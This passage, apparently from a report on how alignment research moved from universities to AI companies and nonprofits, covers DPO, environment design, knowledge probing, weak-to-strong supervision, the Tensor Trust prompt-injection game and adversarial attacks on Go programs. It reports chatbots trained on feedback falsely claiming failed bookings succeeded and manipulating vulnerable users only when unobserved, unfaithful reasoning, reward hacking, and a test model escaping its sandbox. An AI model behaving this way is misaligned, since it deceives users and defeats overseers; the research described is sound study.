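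Any language model therefore has an implied reward. An answer scores well if the model has become more likely to give it than the reference model was. The troublesome *Z*(*x*) is the same for two answers to the same prompt, and Bradley–Terry uses only the gap between scores, so it cancels out. If people prefer answer *y*₁ to answer *y*₂, the loss is

−log σ[β log(π(*y*₁ | *x*) / π_ref(*y*₁ | *x*)) − β log(π(*y*₂ | *x*) / π_ref(*y*₂ | *x*))],

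where σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + exp(−*z*)). Engineers can minimize this directly, without reinforcement learning.

Suppose the reference model gives each of two answers a probability of 1%. Some training raises the preferred answer to 2% and lowers the other to 0.5%. With β = 0.5, the gap in implied reward is 0.5 × log 4, or about 0.69, so the model predicts that people will choose the preferred answer two-thirds of the time. Further training widens the gap and makes the largest changes on pairs that the model still ranks the wrong way round. When Rafailov and colleagues removed this weighting, the model's output could degenerate.

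"Direct Preference Optimization: Your Language Model Is Secretly a Reward Model" tested DPO on models with up to 6 billion parameters. DPO controlled the sentiment of text better than RLHF with PPO, matched or beat it at summarizing and answering single questions, and was much simpler to run. But DPO normally learns from a fixed set of comparisons. In "Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences", agents trained without new comparisons sometimes learned to prolong Pong rallies instead of scoring. They used a different algorithm, but the result is a reason to check whether old comparisons still cover what a model has learned to write.

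"Direct Preference Optimization" came from researchers who had ties to the alignment field but no doctoral group devoted to it. Chelsea Finn, one of the senior authors, had written about inverse reinforcement learning with CHAI's Pieter Abbeel in 2016, and Christiano's publication list includes an early paper with her. The method solves the standard RLHF objective in a different way, so it draws more on the company research than on anything distinctive about the alignment groups.

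Companies adopted DPO quickly. In 2024, Meta reported using it to train Llama 3, alongside a reward model that helped select good answers. Three of DPO's lead authors also moved to companies. In June 2026, the Stanford IRIS Lab's alumni page listed Eric Mitchell at OpenAI, Archit Sharma at Google DeepMind and Rafael Rafailov at Thinking Machines, an AI start-up. This makes DPO a clearer case than RLHF of a university method and its inventors both reaching companies.

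### Preferences beside automatic checks

Some rewards need no human judgement. A program can award a point when code passes a set of tests or when the answer to a mathematics problem matches the known solution. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported in January 2025 that it had used such rewards to train its R1 model on reasoning tasks. It avoided neural reward models for these tasks because the model being trained might learn to exploit them during long training. In a later stage, it used reward models to judge helpfulness and harmlessness, which no simple test can measure.

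The division also makes sense for the household robot. A thermometer can show whether the fish is cooked, but only the family can say whether they enjoyed it. Reward hacking is still possible with an automatic check, since a robot could hold the thermometer over the stove.

DPO also remained an active area of research. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) presents it as a way to train on preference data without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback, another model rather than a person makes the comparisons, which is cheaper but passes that model's mistakes on to the one being trained.

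Labs still use preference data where quality is a matter of judgement, but automatic checks have replaced some of it where answers are clearly right or wrong. The frontier labs publish too little to show how much of their training used each in 2026.

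## Research taken into company laboratories

Several people who went from an alignment group to a frontier lab kept publishing, so readers can compare their work before and after the move. The table gives a date by which each was working at the company, though some had arrived earlier. Dragan and Bowman were already professors when they moved.

| Person | University work | Company | What persisted |
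|---|---|---|---|
| Michael Dennis | Choosing an agent's training environments | Google DeepMind, 2023 | Question, and the method in one later paper |
| Collin Burns | Finding out what a language model knows | OpenAI, December 2023; Anthropic, December 2024 | Question and part of the method |
| Micah Carroll | Systems that change what their users want | OpenAI, December 2025 | Nothing specific so far |
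| Rohin Shah | Inferring preferences from the state of a room | DeepMind, October 2022 | Only a very broad question |
| Anca Dragan | Robots that work with people | Google DeepMind, February 2024 | Only a very broad question |
| Sam Toyer | Attacks on language models | OpenAI, December 2024 | Question and artefacts |
| Sam Bowman | Supervising and checking language models | Anthropic, 2022 | Question and method |

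### Michael Dennis and the design of training worlds

An agent can train only in the environments its designers provide, and designers overlook things. As a doctoral student at CHAI, Dennis worked on automating the choice of environments. *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques and colleagues, 2020) introduced *unsupervised environment design*, in which the developer specifies only what can vary, such as where the walls of a maze go, and an algorithm picks the settings to train on.

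Picking at random almost never produces anything as structured as a maze. Picking whatever makes the agent score lowest tends to produce mazes with no way out. Dennis and colleagues picked by *regret*, the gap between the best score that any agent could get in an environment and the score this agent gets. Suppose the household robot can practise in three kitchens:

| Kitchen | Best possible score | Robot's score | Regret |
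|---|---|---|---|
| Fridge in plain view | 10 | 9 | 1 |
| Fridge behind a folding door | 8 | 2 | 6 |
| Fridge locked, no key | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An adversary that minimizes the robot's score chooses the locked fridge, where there is nothing to learn, while one that maximizes regret chooses the folding door.

Nobody knows the best possible score in a newly invented environment, so the team's algorithm, PAIRED, estimates it with a second agent:

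1. The adversary, a neural network, builds an environment.
2. The agent in training (the protagonist) and a rival (the antagonist) each attempt it several times.
3. The regret is the antagonist's best score minus the protagonist's average.
4. Reinforcement learning adjusts the adversary and the antagonist to raise the regret, and the protagonist to lower it.

If faster solutions score higher, the adversary does best by building the easiest task that only the antagonist can solve, so the tasks get harder as the protagonist improves. Dennis and colleagues proved that if training settles, with the adversary and antagonist responding as well as they jointly can, the protagonist ends up with the policy that has the smallest worst-case regret. They noted that training several agents together does not always settle.

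The agents then attempted human-designed mazes. PAIRED's agents solved one called Labyrinth in 40% of trials and another, called Maze, in 18%. Agents trained against the score-minimizing adversary solved them in 10% and 0% of trials, and agents trained on random layouts solved neither.

Most of the paper presents this as a way to get more complex behaviour and better performance in unfamiliar places. Dennis and colleagues made the safety argument in the impact statement, where they wrote that many of the risks of AI come from a system acting unexpectedly in a situation its designer had not considered, and that automatically generated hard cases might expose such problems before deployment. They listed better automated weapons among the possible harms. A gift from the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a nonprofit, funded the work, and Google paid for the computing.

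Dennis joined DeepMind in 2023. MATS's *Michael Dennis* places him on its Open-Endedness team and credits him with work on the first two versions of Genie. Genie is a *world model*, a neural network that generates an environment frame by frame as somebody plays in it. The first version, which Bruce, Dennis and colleagues (2024) presented in February 2024, has 11 billion parameters and three main parts. One encodes video in a compact form. Another infers which of eight unnamed actions best explains the change between successive frames. The third predicts the next frame from the earlier frames and the chosen action. The training videos had no record of which buttons the players had pressed, so the model had to learn the controls from the footage alone.

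Bruce and colleagues hoped such worlds would help train generalist agents. Ten months later, *Genie 2* (Parker-Holder, Ball and colleagues, 2024) announced a successor that generates 3D worlds and advertised it as a source of unlimited training environments for general agents. Its authors include Dennis and Satinder Singh, whom CHAI lists among its faculty.

Genie addresses the same question as Dennis's doctoral work, which is where an agent's training environments should come from, but it uses a different method. It learns from video and does not calculate regret, so someone still has to decide which of the many worlds it can generate are worth training in.

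### Regret as a remedy for learning the wrong goal

The method reappeared in a 2025 paper on goal misgeneralization. Krueger's team and Shah's DeepMind team had named that problem in 2022. In the best-known example, Krueger's team trained an agent on a video game in which a coin always lay at the far right of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent ran past it to the right-hand end. It was still good at the game but had learned the wrong goal.

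In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues studied when goal misgeneralization would survive training. Dennis and Krueger are the last two of the paper's seven authors, and another was at Cambridge, where Krueger had started his group.

The robot that has learned to cook any meat it finds could pass training if few of the training homes have pets. If only 1% do, and the robot scores 1 in homes without pets and 0 in the others, its average is 0.99. Engineers who accept any average within 0.02 of a perfect 1 may accept this robot, which would then score 0 in the home of a customer with a cat. Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved that this can happen whenever the share of training environments that reveal the flaw is no larger than the shortfall the engineers tolerate.

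An adversary that maximizes regret would send the same robot to homes with pets every time. The robot's regret there is 1, far above the tolerance of 0.02, so the engineers would have to keep training. More generally, by the second theorem, if a policy's worst-case regret is within some tolerance of the smallest achievable, its average score is within that tolerance of the best possible on any mix of the environments, however different from the training mix.

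The experiments put a simulated mouse in three kinds of maze:

- The mouse should find the cheese, but in most training mazes the cheese is in the top left corner, so the mouse may learn to go to the corner.
- The cheese usually sits on a dish, so the mouse may learn to look for the dish.
- The mouse should open chests with keys. Training mazes mostly have three keys and ten chests, so it may learn to hoard keys, which is a waste of time where there are ten keys and three chests.

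With ordinary training on random mazes, the mouse learned the wrong goal in the corner and chest mazes unless at least about 10% of the training mazes distinguished that goal from the intended one. In the dish mazes, 1% was enough. Every regret-based method succeeded at 1% in the corner mazes. The strongest method combined an adversary that can edit mazes with an exact calculation of the best possible score. It worked in all three settings even when only one training maze in 100,000 distinguished the two goals.

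Nobody can calculate the best possible score exactly outside a toy maze. When the researchers estimated it from the best score the mouse had achieved, the editing adversary did worse in the chest mazes than ordinary training did. High scores were hard to reach by luck in mazes with few chests, so the estimate was too low there and made it seem that the mouse had little left to learn from them.

The theorem also assumes that the reward is correct in the rare environments. If the designer forgot to penalize cooking the cat, the adversary could visit every home with a pet and find no regret. Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge this and cite the 2017 paper on inverse reward design, which was about that kind of omission.

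Environment design was a way to train more capable agents from the start, and its inventors hoped it would also make agents safer. The company's world models advanced the capability aim on a far larger scale than the maze experiments advanced the safety aim. This imbalance matters because, as Abdel Sadek and colleagues warn, following earlier work, an agent that is competent everywhere but has the wrong goal is worse than one that is merely incompetent. But the capability research may also help the safety research. Abdel Sadek and colleagues' method needs a very wide range of training situations, and they name Genie as one possible source.

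### Collin Burns and what a language model knows

Burns was in the second year of a Berkeley doctorate with Jacob Steinhardt and Dan Klein when the three of them and Haotian Ye published *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022). RLHF rewards answers that people approve of, and people sometimes approve of false ones. The team wanted to find out what a model represents as true without relying on its answers or on labels showing which were right.

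Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), uses the fact that a statement and its negation cannot both be true:

1. Answer each question both ways. "Is a cat a mammal?" becomes one text ending in "Yes" and one ending in "No".
2. Run both texts through the model and record its activations, the numbers it computes internally. Subtract the average for all the "Yes" texts from each "Yes" text, and likewise for "No", so that the word itself gives less away.
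3. Fit a probe, a simple formula that turns activations into a probability that the text is true.

The probe's loss for each question is

[*p*(Yes) − (1 − *p*(No))]² + min(*p*(Yes), *p*(No))².

The first term penalizes contradiction and the second penalizes low confidence. A probe that assigns 0.9 to "Yes" and 0.2 to "No" has a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05. One that assigns 0.5 to both is consistent but has a loss of 0 + 0.25 = 0.25.

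Across six models and ten sets of questions, CCS was on average about four percentage points more accurate than asking the model directly. It also stayed accurate when the prompt encouraged wrong answers. Its training loss is the same if "true" and "false" are swapped, so the researchers had to determine separately which was which.

Much of the criticism came from other people in this report. Scott Emmons, then a CHAI student, argued in May 2023 that the method's performance came mostly from the paired texts, since a standard statistical technique applied to the same pairs did nearly as well without the special loss. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023), by Shah and other DeepMind researchers, proved that *any* yes-or-no property of a question can satisfy the loss perfectly. For example, a probe could give "Yes" 1 and "No" 0 whenever the question mentions a cat, and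 do the reverse otherwise. Its answers would be perfectly consistent and confident, but they would depend only on whether the question mentions a cat. In one experiment, the researchers added the word "banana" to half the questions and "shed" to the other half, and the probes often learned to detect which word had been added.

Subtracting the averages removes the most conspicuous difference between the texts, the answer word. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) explains that the next most conspicuous difference may not be truth. It proposes sorting the questions into clusters by their activations and subtracting the averages within each cluster, which would separate the "banana" texts from the "shed" texts before probing. This helps with distractions, but it cannot distinguish what the model believes from what the model thinks somebody else believes.

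By December 2023, Burns was at OpenAI and was the first of 12 authors on a paper about a problem closely related to the earlier one. "Weak-to-Strong Generalization" studies whether models that know more than the people supervising them will learn to do the task well or learn to copy those people's mistakes.

No such models were available to test, so the team used a weak model in place of the person. They trained a model about as good as GPT-2 on correct answers, had it label new questions, and trained GPT-4 on those labels, errors included. They measured success as the share of the performance gap recovered:

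(student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor).

The ceiling is the score the strong model gets when trained on correct labels. If the supervisor scores 60% and the ceiling is 90%, a student that scores 75% has recovered half the gap.

Students usually did better than their supervisors. The largest gains came from changing the loss so that the student could disagree:

loss = (1 − α) × (cost of disagreeing with the supervisor) + α × (cost of doubting its own best guess).

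If the supervisor wrongly labels an answer "no" and the student gives "yes" a probability of 0.9, the student's loss is 2.30 with α at 0, which pushes it strongly towards the mistake. With α at 0.75, the loss is only 0.65. On 22 language tasks, this method recovered nearly 80% of the gap between the GPT-2-level model and GPT-4. But on the comparisons used to train ChatGPT's reward model, ordinary training on weak labels usually recovered 20% or less, and on chess puzzles the weakest supervisors produced almost no gain.

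Burns and his colleagues pointed out that a weak model is a doubtful substitute for a person. A future model may be very good at predicting human errors because it has read so much human writing, whereas GPT-4 had no particular reason to be good at imitating GPT-2's errors. GPT-4 had also read people discussing most of the tasks, but nobody will have written down the answers to superhuman ones. Letting a student overrule its supervisor is also useful only when the student is right, which the supervisor cannot check. In "Super(ficial)-alignment" (2024), Wenkai Yang and colleagues found that strong students behaved well in areas the weak supervisor understood and worse in areas it did not, and that the problem grew as the gap in ability widened.

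Burns moved to Anthropic in December 2024, according to his LinkedIn profile, as cited in MeriTalk's *Trump Administration Taps Chris Fall to Lead CAISI*. While there, he co-wrote "Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models" (June 2025). His co-authors listed on dblp, a computer science bibliography, include Jan Leike, who had also gone from OpenAI to Anthropic, and He He of the NYU group. Their method searches for a set of mutually consistent answers, each of which the model can predict from the rest, and then trains the model on them. It used no human labels, yet on several tests it matched training on correct labels. It failed on concepts that were not already natural to the model, such as one person's arbitrary taste in poems. Critics of CCS had found much the same limit.

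Burns therefore pursued his question at two companies, and the 2025 method again used consistency in place of labels. It is less clear how much of this he owed to Berkeley. Christiano's nonprofit, the Alignment Research Center, had posed nearly the same question in 2021 under the name "eliciting latent knowledge". Burns had also worked with Steinhardt before starting his doctorate, and he left for OpenAI long before most doctoral students finish. His website lists the papers for MMLU and MATH, two benchmarks he built with Steinhardt and Dan Hendrycks. Companies used both for years to report how capable their models were.

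His current employer is uncertain. In April 2026 the US Commerce Department chose him to direct its Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests frontier models, and then replaced him. MeriTalk, citing the *Washington Post*, reported that he was asked to resign as director, but *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) reported that he was still going through onboarding. His website doesn't list an employer.

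### Micah Carroll and systems that change their users

As a doctoral student at CHAI, Carroll studied what happens when an AI system can change people's preferences, which reward learning usually treats as fixed.

Suppose a video service gets five clicks a day from a viewer by showing a varied selection, or 150 in a 30-day month. If it shows conspiracy videos instead, it gets only two clicks a day for the first ten days, but the viewer comes to like them and then clicks eight times a day, for a monthly total of 180. A system that maximizes today's clicks will show the varied selection, while one that maximizes clicks over the month will show the conspiracy videos and change the viewer's tastes.

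Carroll's 2022 paper with Hadfield-Menell, Russell and Dragan, "Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems", proposed checking, before a recommender system is deployed, whether it would manipulate users' tastes. A model learns from past records how people's tastes respond to what they see, and predicts how they would respond to the new system. The designers choose a baseline of acceptable change, such as how tastes would drift if the system did not interfere, and penalize departures from it. With simulated users, the penalized system avoided manipulation and still attracted clicks. Choosing the baseline is hard because no viewer's taste develops without influence.

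In 2024, Carroll returned to the problem of aligning AI with people whose preferences can change, working with Russell, Dragan and others. They compared eight definitions of alignment and found that each either gave the AI a reason to influence people or made it too cautious to be very useful.

In November 2024, Marcus Williams, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues extended the question to chatbots in "On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback". They used reinforcement learning to train language models to earn approval from simulated users, who asked for things like personal advice or help with a booking. Some models learned to claim that a booking had gone through when it had failed. One told a simulated user who was recovering from drug addiction to take a little methamphetamine to get through the working week.

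More worryingly, when only 2% of the simulated users were open to manipulation, the model learned to recognize and manipulate them while behaving properly with everyone else, so a spot check of ordinary conversations would probably have found nothing wrong. Filtering the training data with another language model helped in some settings but led to subtler manipulation in others.

Language models played the users, and the researchers wrote the vulnerable ones to reward bad advice, so the experiment cannot show how often real people would reward it. Some evidence from real users came soon after, in April 2025, when OpenAI withdrew an update that had made GPT-4o absurdly flattering. The company later said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had weakened the signal that kept flattery in check. The flattery was milder than the behaviour in the experiment,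 but the model had the same incentive to please users.

By December 2025, Carroll and Williams had both co-written "Monitoring Monitorability", an OpenAI paper on how well a monitor can detect misbehaviour by reading a model's reasoning. Such monitoring would help catch a manipulative chatbot, but it would also help catch almost any other misbehaviour, so the paper does not meet the standard for carried research. Carroll's clearest extension of his question to a new subject, from recommender systems to language models, came before he left the university. CHAI's alumni section omits him, and adding him to the earlier count would put eight of 21 people at frontier labs.

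Smitha Milli also went to a company but has stayed closer to the original subject. Russell lists a 2023 study by Carroll and Milli on the emotional and political effects of Twitter's ranking algorithm. According to the Center for Human-Compatible AI, Milli's work at Meta is to evaluate systems that interact with people in feedback loops and design better objectives for those systems.

### Shah, Dragan and the plan at Google DeepMind

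Shah's thesis began from the observation that people have already arranged the world to suit themselves. A robot that finds an intact vase in the middle of a busy room can infer, without seeing anyone act, that people have taken care to walk around it and so would rather it stayed intact. Shah also wrote about the benefits of assistance games over reward learning.

He was at DeepMind by October 2022, when his team published its paper on goal misgeneralization. In April 2025 he was the first of 30 authors on "An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security", which sets out how Google DeepMind hopes to prevent severe harm from AI that matches skilled people at most mental tasks. The paper divides the risks into misuse by people, misalignment, honest mistakes, and structural risks that no single person or system causes, and concentrates on the first two.

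The plan has two lines of defence against misalignment. The first is to train a model that has the right aims, partly through *amplified oversight*, in which AI systems help people judge work that is too hard for them to judge alone. The second, in case the first fails, is to treat the model like an untrustworthy employee, limiting what it can access and monitoring what it does. The plan assumes that AI will improve without very large sudden jumps, so that the company can test each defence on one generation of models before relying on it for the next. If that assumption is wrong, much of the plan loses its basis. The paper presents the plan as a research agenda with many unsolved parts.

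The main plan does not depend on inferring people's preferences from the state of a room. Shah kept the aim of building AI that does what people want, but that aim is too broad to count as research he took with him.

Dragan, the last author, had co-written the papers on cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, the off switch and inverse reward design. In February 2024 Google DeepMind named her head of its new AI safety and alignment organization. At the time she split her week between the company and Berkeley, and the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) still lists only her Berkeley post. The other authors include Emmons and Alex Turner, both formerly at CHAI.

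Dragan was as well placed as anyone to bring assistance games into a frontier lab. Yet they are not one of the main defences in the company's 2025 plan, which suggests that something other than ignorance of the idea kept them out. The company needed something it could apply to models it was already training. A plan that relied on solving a game over every goal a user might have would have been of little use, because the method that solved such a game for building houses in Minecraft appeared only in the same month as the plan.

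### Sam Toyer and a game of stolen passwords

Toyer's best-known work at CHAI was Tensor Trust, a 2023 online game made with Olivia Watkins, Russell and others. Each player writes instructions telling a language model to let people into an account only if they give the right password. Other players try to talk the model into letting them in anyway. This is *prompt injection*, in which a model follows instructions contained in text it should only process. Players produced more than 126,000 attacks, which the team released as a dataset.

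OpenAI researchers used it in April 2024 to test a method for teaching models whose instructions take priority. By that December, Toyer was at the company and was an author of "Deliberative Alignment", which trains models to reason about written safety rules before they answer. One of the paper's tests was StrongREJECT, a benchmark that Toyer, Watkins and Emmons had helped to build at Berkeley. It measures whether an attempt to get round a model's safety training produces anything harmful, since many supposed successes produce only useless text.

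Work on Toyer's research question and use of Tensor Trust both continued after he moved to OpenAI. But Tensor Trust had reached the company while he was finishing his doctorate, and anyone could download it, so OpenAI might have used it even if he had gone elsewhere.

### The NYU group and Sam Bowman

To test a method of scalable oversight, researchers need questions that the supervisor cannot answer but somebody else can, so that they can check the result. In 2023 the NYU group built GPQA, a set of 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Specialists wrote the questions, and other specialists in the same subject checked them by trying to answer them. Highly educated people from different fields then tried too, with full use of the web. The specialists who checked the questions answered 65% correctly. The people from other fields answered 34% correctly, after spending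 more than half an hour on each question on average. GPT-4 scored 39%, and guessing would have given 25%.

Companies adopted GPQA as a standard way to advertise how much science their models know, and by late 2025 the leading models were scoring above 90% on its most reliable subset. These high scores limit GPQA's original use, because a model that knows the answers can now stand in for an unreliable adviser only if researchers tell it to mislead.

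The group used people as the advisers in another 2023 experiment. A judge answered questions about a story without reading it. In *consultancy*, one adviser who had read the story argued for an answer, which was wrong half the time. In *debate*, two advisers argued for opposite answers and quoted passages to support them. Judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after a consultation. An earlier NYU study with much shorter exchanges had found no benefit from debate, so it seems to need enough time for one side to show that the other is wrong.

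Bowman's work at NYU and at Anthropic overlapped for about two years, so it is hard to say which way ideas moved between them, but one line of research is easy to follow. In May 2023, Miles Turpin, Bowman and two colleagues showed that the reasoning a language model writes may not be the reason for its answer. They gave models example questions whose correct answer was always "(A)". The models then tended to choose "(A)" for new questions and wrote plausible explanations that did not mention the pattern. Accuracy fell by as much as 36 percentage points on some sets of tasks.

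Two years later, Bowman and colleagues at Anthropic used the same method to study the same question in models trained to reason at length. They added hints about the answer to the test questions and looked at the cases in which a hint changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reported using the hint in only 25% of those cases, and DeepSeek's R1 in 39%. Their paper, "Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think", has nearly the same title as the 2023 paper.

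Bowman was still at Anthropic in April 2026, when an article by Kai Williams, reprinted by Fred Talks (2026), described him as a safety researcher there. An early version of a new model had escaped the isolated system in which the company was testing it, and had emailed him about it while he was eating a sandwich in a park.

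## Nonprofits that graduates and their teachers founded or joined

Michael Dennis, Collin Burns and Sam Toyer joined companies, which gave them access to large computers and professional engineers. Adam Gleave and Dan Hendrycks, who studied at Berkeley in the same years, founded nonprofits that could provide both. Gleave founded FAR AI and Hendrycks founded the Center for AI Safety, and each nonprofit continued its founder's doctoral research.

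### What a nonprofit can offer

FAR AI began in July 2022 as the Fund for Alignment Research. Its leaders were Gleave and Scott Emmons, doctoral students at Berkeley; Claudia Shi, a doctoral student at Columbia; and Ethan Perez, who had just finished a doctorate at NYU. They had noticed that many academic and independent researchers wanted more collaborators but had no good way to hire them. The Fund for Alignment Research offered "a technical team as a service": it would recruit, train and manage engineers to work on other people's projects free of charge. It was trying this out with Jacob Steinhardt's lab at Berkeley and David Krueger's at Cambridge.

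Students can't easily replace engineers. A doctoral student has to write a thesis, and maintaining the software for someone else's experiment does little to advance it.

Computing power is the other attraction. FAR AI's best-known experiment was an attack on programs that play the board game Go, and training the attacker took the equivalent of about 2,200 days on one V100, a data-center chip. A university group with eight such chips would have had to run them nonstop for nine months. FAR AI later set up its own computing cluster.

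A nonprofit can also do research that wouldn't help sell a product. In *What's New at FAR.AI* (2023), the organisation says it chooses research that is too large for an individual academic and does not serve the interests of for-profit companies. The Go attack fits that description well, since a company probably would not have paid for it.

FAR AI's weakness is its funding. At first it was legally a project of another charity, so it could not hire anyone directly, according to *Operations Manager* (2022), an early job advertisement. Its engineers were contractors. At the end of 2023, it had enough funding to add one or two technical staff but wanted to add five. Two years later it had much more money. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) names five principal supporters for 2025, including Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) and the AI Safety Fund. The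 Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft founded, backs the AI Safety Fund, so some of FAR AI's money may come indirectly from companies whose models it studies.

Nonprofits can also lose their donors. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX gave the Center for AI Safety $6.5 million between May and September 2022 and collapsed that November. A year later, FTX's bankruptcy advisers asked a court for the power to demand records of the payments.

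### A robot that wins by falling over

The Go attack grew out of Gleave's work at Berkeley. Researchers already knew that changes to a picture too small for people to see can make an image classifier mislabel it. But someone who wants to confuse a self-driving car usually can't edit what its camera records, and can only do something odd in front of it. In *Adversarial Policies* (2019), Gleave, Dennis and colleagues asked whether odd behaviour alone would be enough to confuse an AI system. All six authors were at Berkeley, including Stuart Russell, who supervised Gleave's doctorate.

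They used simulated humanoid robots that other researchers had trained by *self-play*, in which agents improve by playing against versions of themselves. In one game, a runner tries to cross a line and a blocker tries to stop it. Gleave and colleagues froze the runner, which they called the victim, and trained a new blocker, the adversary, to beat it. Once the victim stops learning, the adversary can treat it as part of the scenery, and the game becomes an ordinary problem for a single agent:

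P(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) = Σ π(*b* | *s*) × *T*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*, *b*).

Here *s* is the current state, *a* is the adversary's action and *s*′ is the next state. The victim takes action *b* with probability π(*b* | *s*), *T* gives the probability of each outcome under the rules of the game, and the sum covers every action the victim might take. The adversary doesn't need to know π, only to play against the victim many times.

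A normal blocker won 47% of games against this runner. The adversary won 86%, after less than 3% as much training as the runner. It collapsed into a contorted heap and never stood up, yet the runner usually failed to reach the line.

To check whether the adversary was winning by tripping the runner, the team repeated the games with a runner that could not see its opponent's position. This runner did worse against the normal blocker, losing 78% of games, but it won 99% against the adversary. This showed that the sight of the adversary lying in a heap on the ground had been causing the runner to lose.

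Results were weaker in a sumo game, where falling over means losing. The adversary learned to kneel in the middle of the ring. One victim fell over trying to tackle it in 88% of games, but against two other victims it did worse than ordinary opponents. Retraining a victim against its adversary protected it well from that adversary but not at all from the next one the team trained.

These robots were clumsier than people, however, and a more capable agent might not have been fooled.

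### Beating KataGo

Go was a much harder test. Two players take turns placing stones on a grid, and capture a group of stones by surrounding it. KataGo was the strongest publicly available program. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, and a search then examines how the game might continue. KataGo gets stronger as it examines more positions per move, called visits. With no search, it plays about as well as one of Europe's top 100 players, and with 4,096 visits it is far better than any human.

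Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, could run KataGo's network on any position but did not use its internal weights. They trained an adversary in three steps:

1. Freeze KataGo and have a new network play against it, learning only from its own moves.
2. When the new network searches ahead, use KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. An ordinary search assumes that the opponent thinks the same way as the player.
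3. Start with an early, weak version of KataGo and switch to a stronger one each time the adversary wins reliably.

The first adversary exploited the scoring rules. It secured one corner, left a few hopeless stones in KataGo's territory and passed its turn. KataGo passed too, which ended the game. Human players would have agreed that those stones were dead, but under the computer rules they stopped KataGo from scoring the area around them. The adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo when KataGo played without search, and took 0.13% as much computing to train as KataGo. Some Go players objected that it was winning on a technicality. The researchers then stopped KataGo from passing too early, and the adversary lost all of its next 1,000 games.

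They trained a second adversary against the patched program, and it exposed a real weakness. The adversary gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then slowly surrounds the ring. KataGo's network rates such rings as almost impossible to capture. It typically estimates KataGo's chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before KataGo loses the ring.

| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Won by the adversary |
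|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

More search helps, but at 10 million visits KataGo needs over an hour per move on a good home computer.

The adversary is bad at Go, even though it beats KataGo, which beats professionals. Tony Wang, the paper's first author and a novice player, beat the adversary by 65.5 and 36.5 points.

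People can learn the trick. Kellin Pelrine, another of the researchers, studied the adversary's games and then played without a computer's help. *Human games*, the project's record of these matches, shows Pelrine winning 14 of 15 games against the strongest program then available on a popular Go server. Pelrine also captured the ring in the fifteenth game, but the program was far enough ahead to win anyway. Pelrine even won after giving the program a nine-stone head start, with which a top human would almost never lose. News reports called Pelrine an amateur, which is true but a little misleading, since Pelrine was one level below the top amateur rank, according to Vice's *A Human Amateur Beat a Top Go-Playing AI Using a Simple Trick*. But other enthusiasts have since used the trick against several programs, and Gleave, McLean and colleagues (2023), in *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising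 Failure Modes*, point readers to a video that teaches it.

### Three defences

KataGo's developer, David Wu, responded in December 2022 by starting some of the program's practice games, fewer than one in a thousand, from positions in which a ring was in danger. The original adversary soon stopped winning. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested whether this defence and two others would survive new attacks.

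| Defence | New attack | Visits by the defended program | Won by the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice positions, December 2023 | Gift of two stones | 512 | 91% |
| Practice positions, May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Last attacker in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
| Different type of neural network | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

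In the gift attack, which was new, KataGo needlessly gave up two stones, apparently because it predicted that it could capture one back. A rule against repeating an earlier position made that recapture illegal. KataGo had trained under this rule, and the network's input marks the moves the rule forbids.

For the second defence, the team alternated between training an attacker and training KataGo to beat it. After nine rounds, KataGo beat every earlier attacker at normal levels of search. But the separately trained attacker still won 81% of games, using less than 5% as much computing as the defence. The defence worked better when KataGo searched more, and at 4,096 visits the same attacker won only 4% of games.

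The third defence tested Wu's theory that KataGo might judge small rings correctly but fail on large ones because its network is convolutional and builds up its view of the board from small neighbourhoods. Tseng and colleagues trained a strong Go program on a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. The program won two of three games against professionals, but the ring attack still beat it. The researchers suspect that self-play causes the weakness, since an agent that plays only against copies of itself may never see the positions it misjudges.

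Training against known attacks took little computing. Finding the attacks took 18 times as much, which suggests that less compute-intensive ways of generating varied attacks would help most. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes one such method, MADRID, which doesn't train an opponent to find situations that make an agent fail.

Go programs should have been easy to defend against attack. They play far better than people, an attacker can only make legal moves, and a human can learn to protect a ring of stones in minutes. The result also matters for RLHF, because a language model in training is in the attacker's position and gains whenever the reward model makes a mistake in its favour. But Wang and colleagues say Go programs may be unusually vulnerable, and nobody has shown that reward models fail in the same way or as often.

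The research moved from Berkeley to FAR AI in stages:

| Research | Berkeley | FAR AI | MIT and Mila |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated robots, 2019 | All of it | – | – |
| Attack on KataGo, 2022 | Dennis devised the board position that inspired the project; Yawen Duan ran early experiments; Russell and Sergey Levine advised | Staff tested other Go programs, built the passing defence and ran many of the evaluations | Wang (MIT) invented the search method; Pelrine (FAR AI and Mila) analysed the games |
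| Defences, 2024 | None | Tom Tseng wrote most of the code and ran most of the experiments; Gleave managed the project | Wang and Pelrine advised |

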